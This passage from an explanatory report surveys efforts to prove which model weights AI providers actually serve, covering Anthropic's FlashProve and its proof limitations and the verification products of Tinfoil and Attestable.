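No large AI developer appears to have offered researchers such proof for its closed models by early December 2026. Anthropic has come closest with FlashProve, but it demonstrated the system on Meta's model, not on Claude, and describes it as "intermediate progress". Constantin reports that Anthropic sees outside evaluators as possible users, who could use the system to confirm that they are testing the model the public gets.

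FlashProve also needs outside review. Anthropic used Claude to help build it and wrote machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the machine-checked version and the working code all match. An error in the checking software could let a false proof pass.

Smaller companies are trying to sell verification. Tinfoil offers its weight checks to customers, and wrote in February 2026 that it had not seen another provider give the same guarantee. In August, the startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs of language models practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable's system was still limited to 16,000 tokens and whole-number versions of the model's main calculations, and that the company called its speed measurements alpha results.
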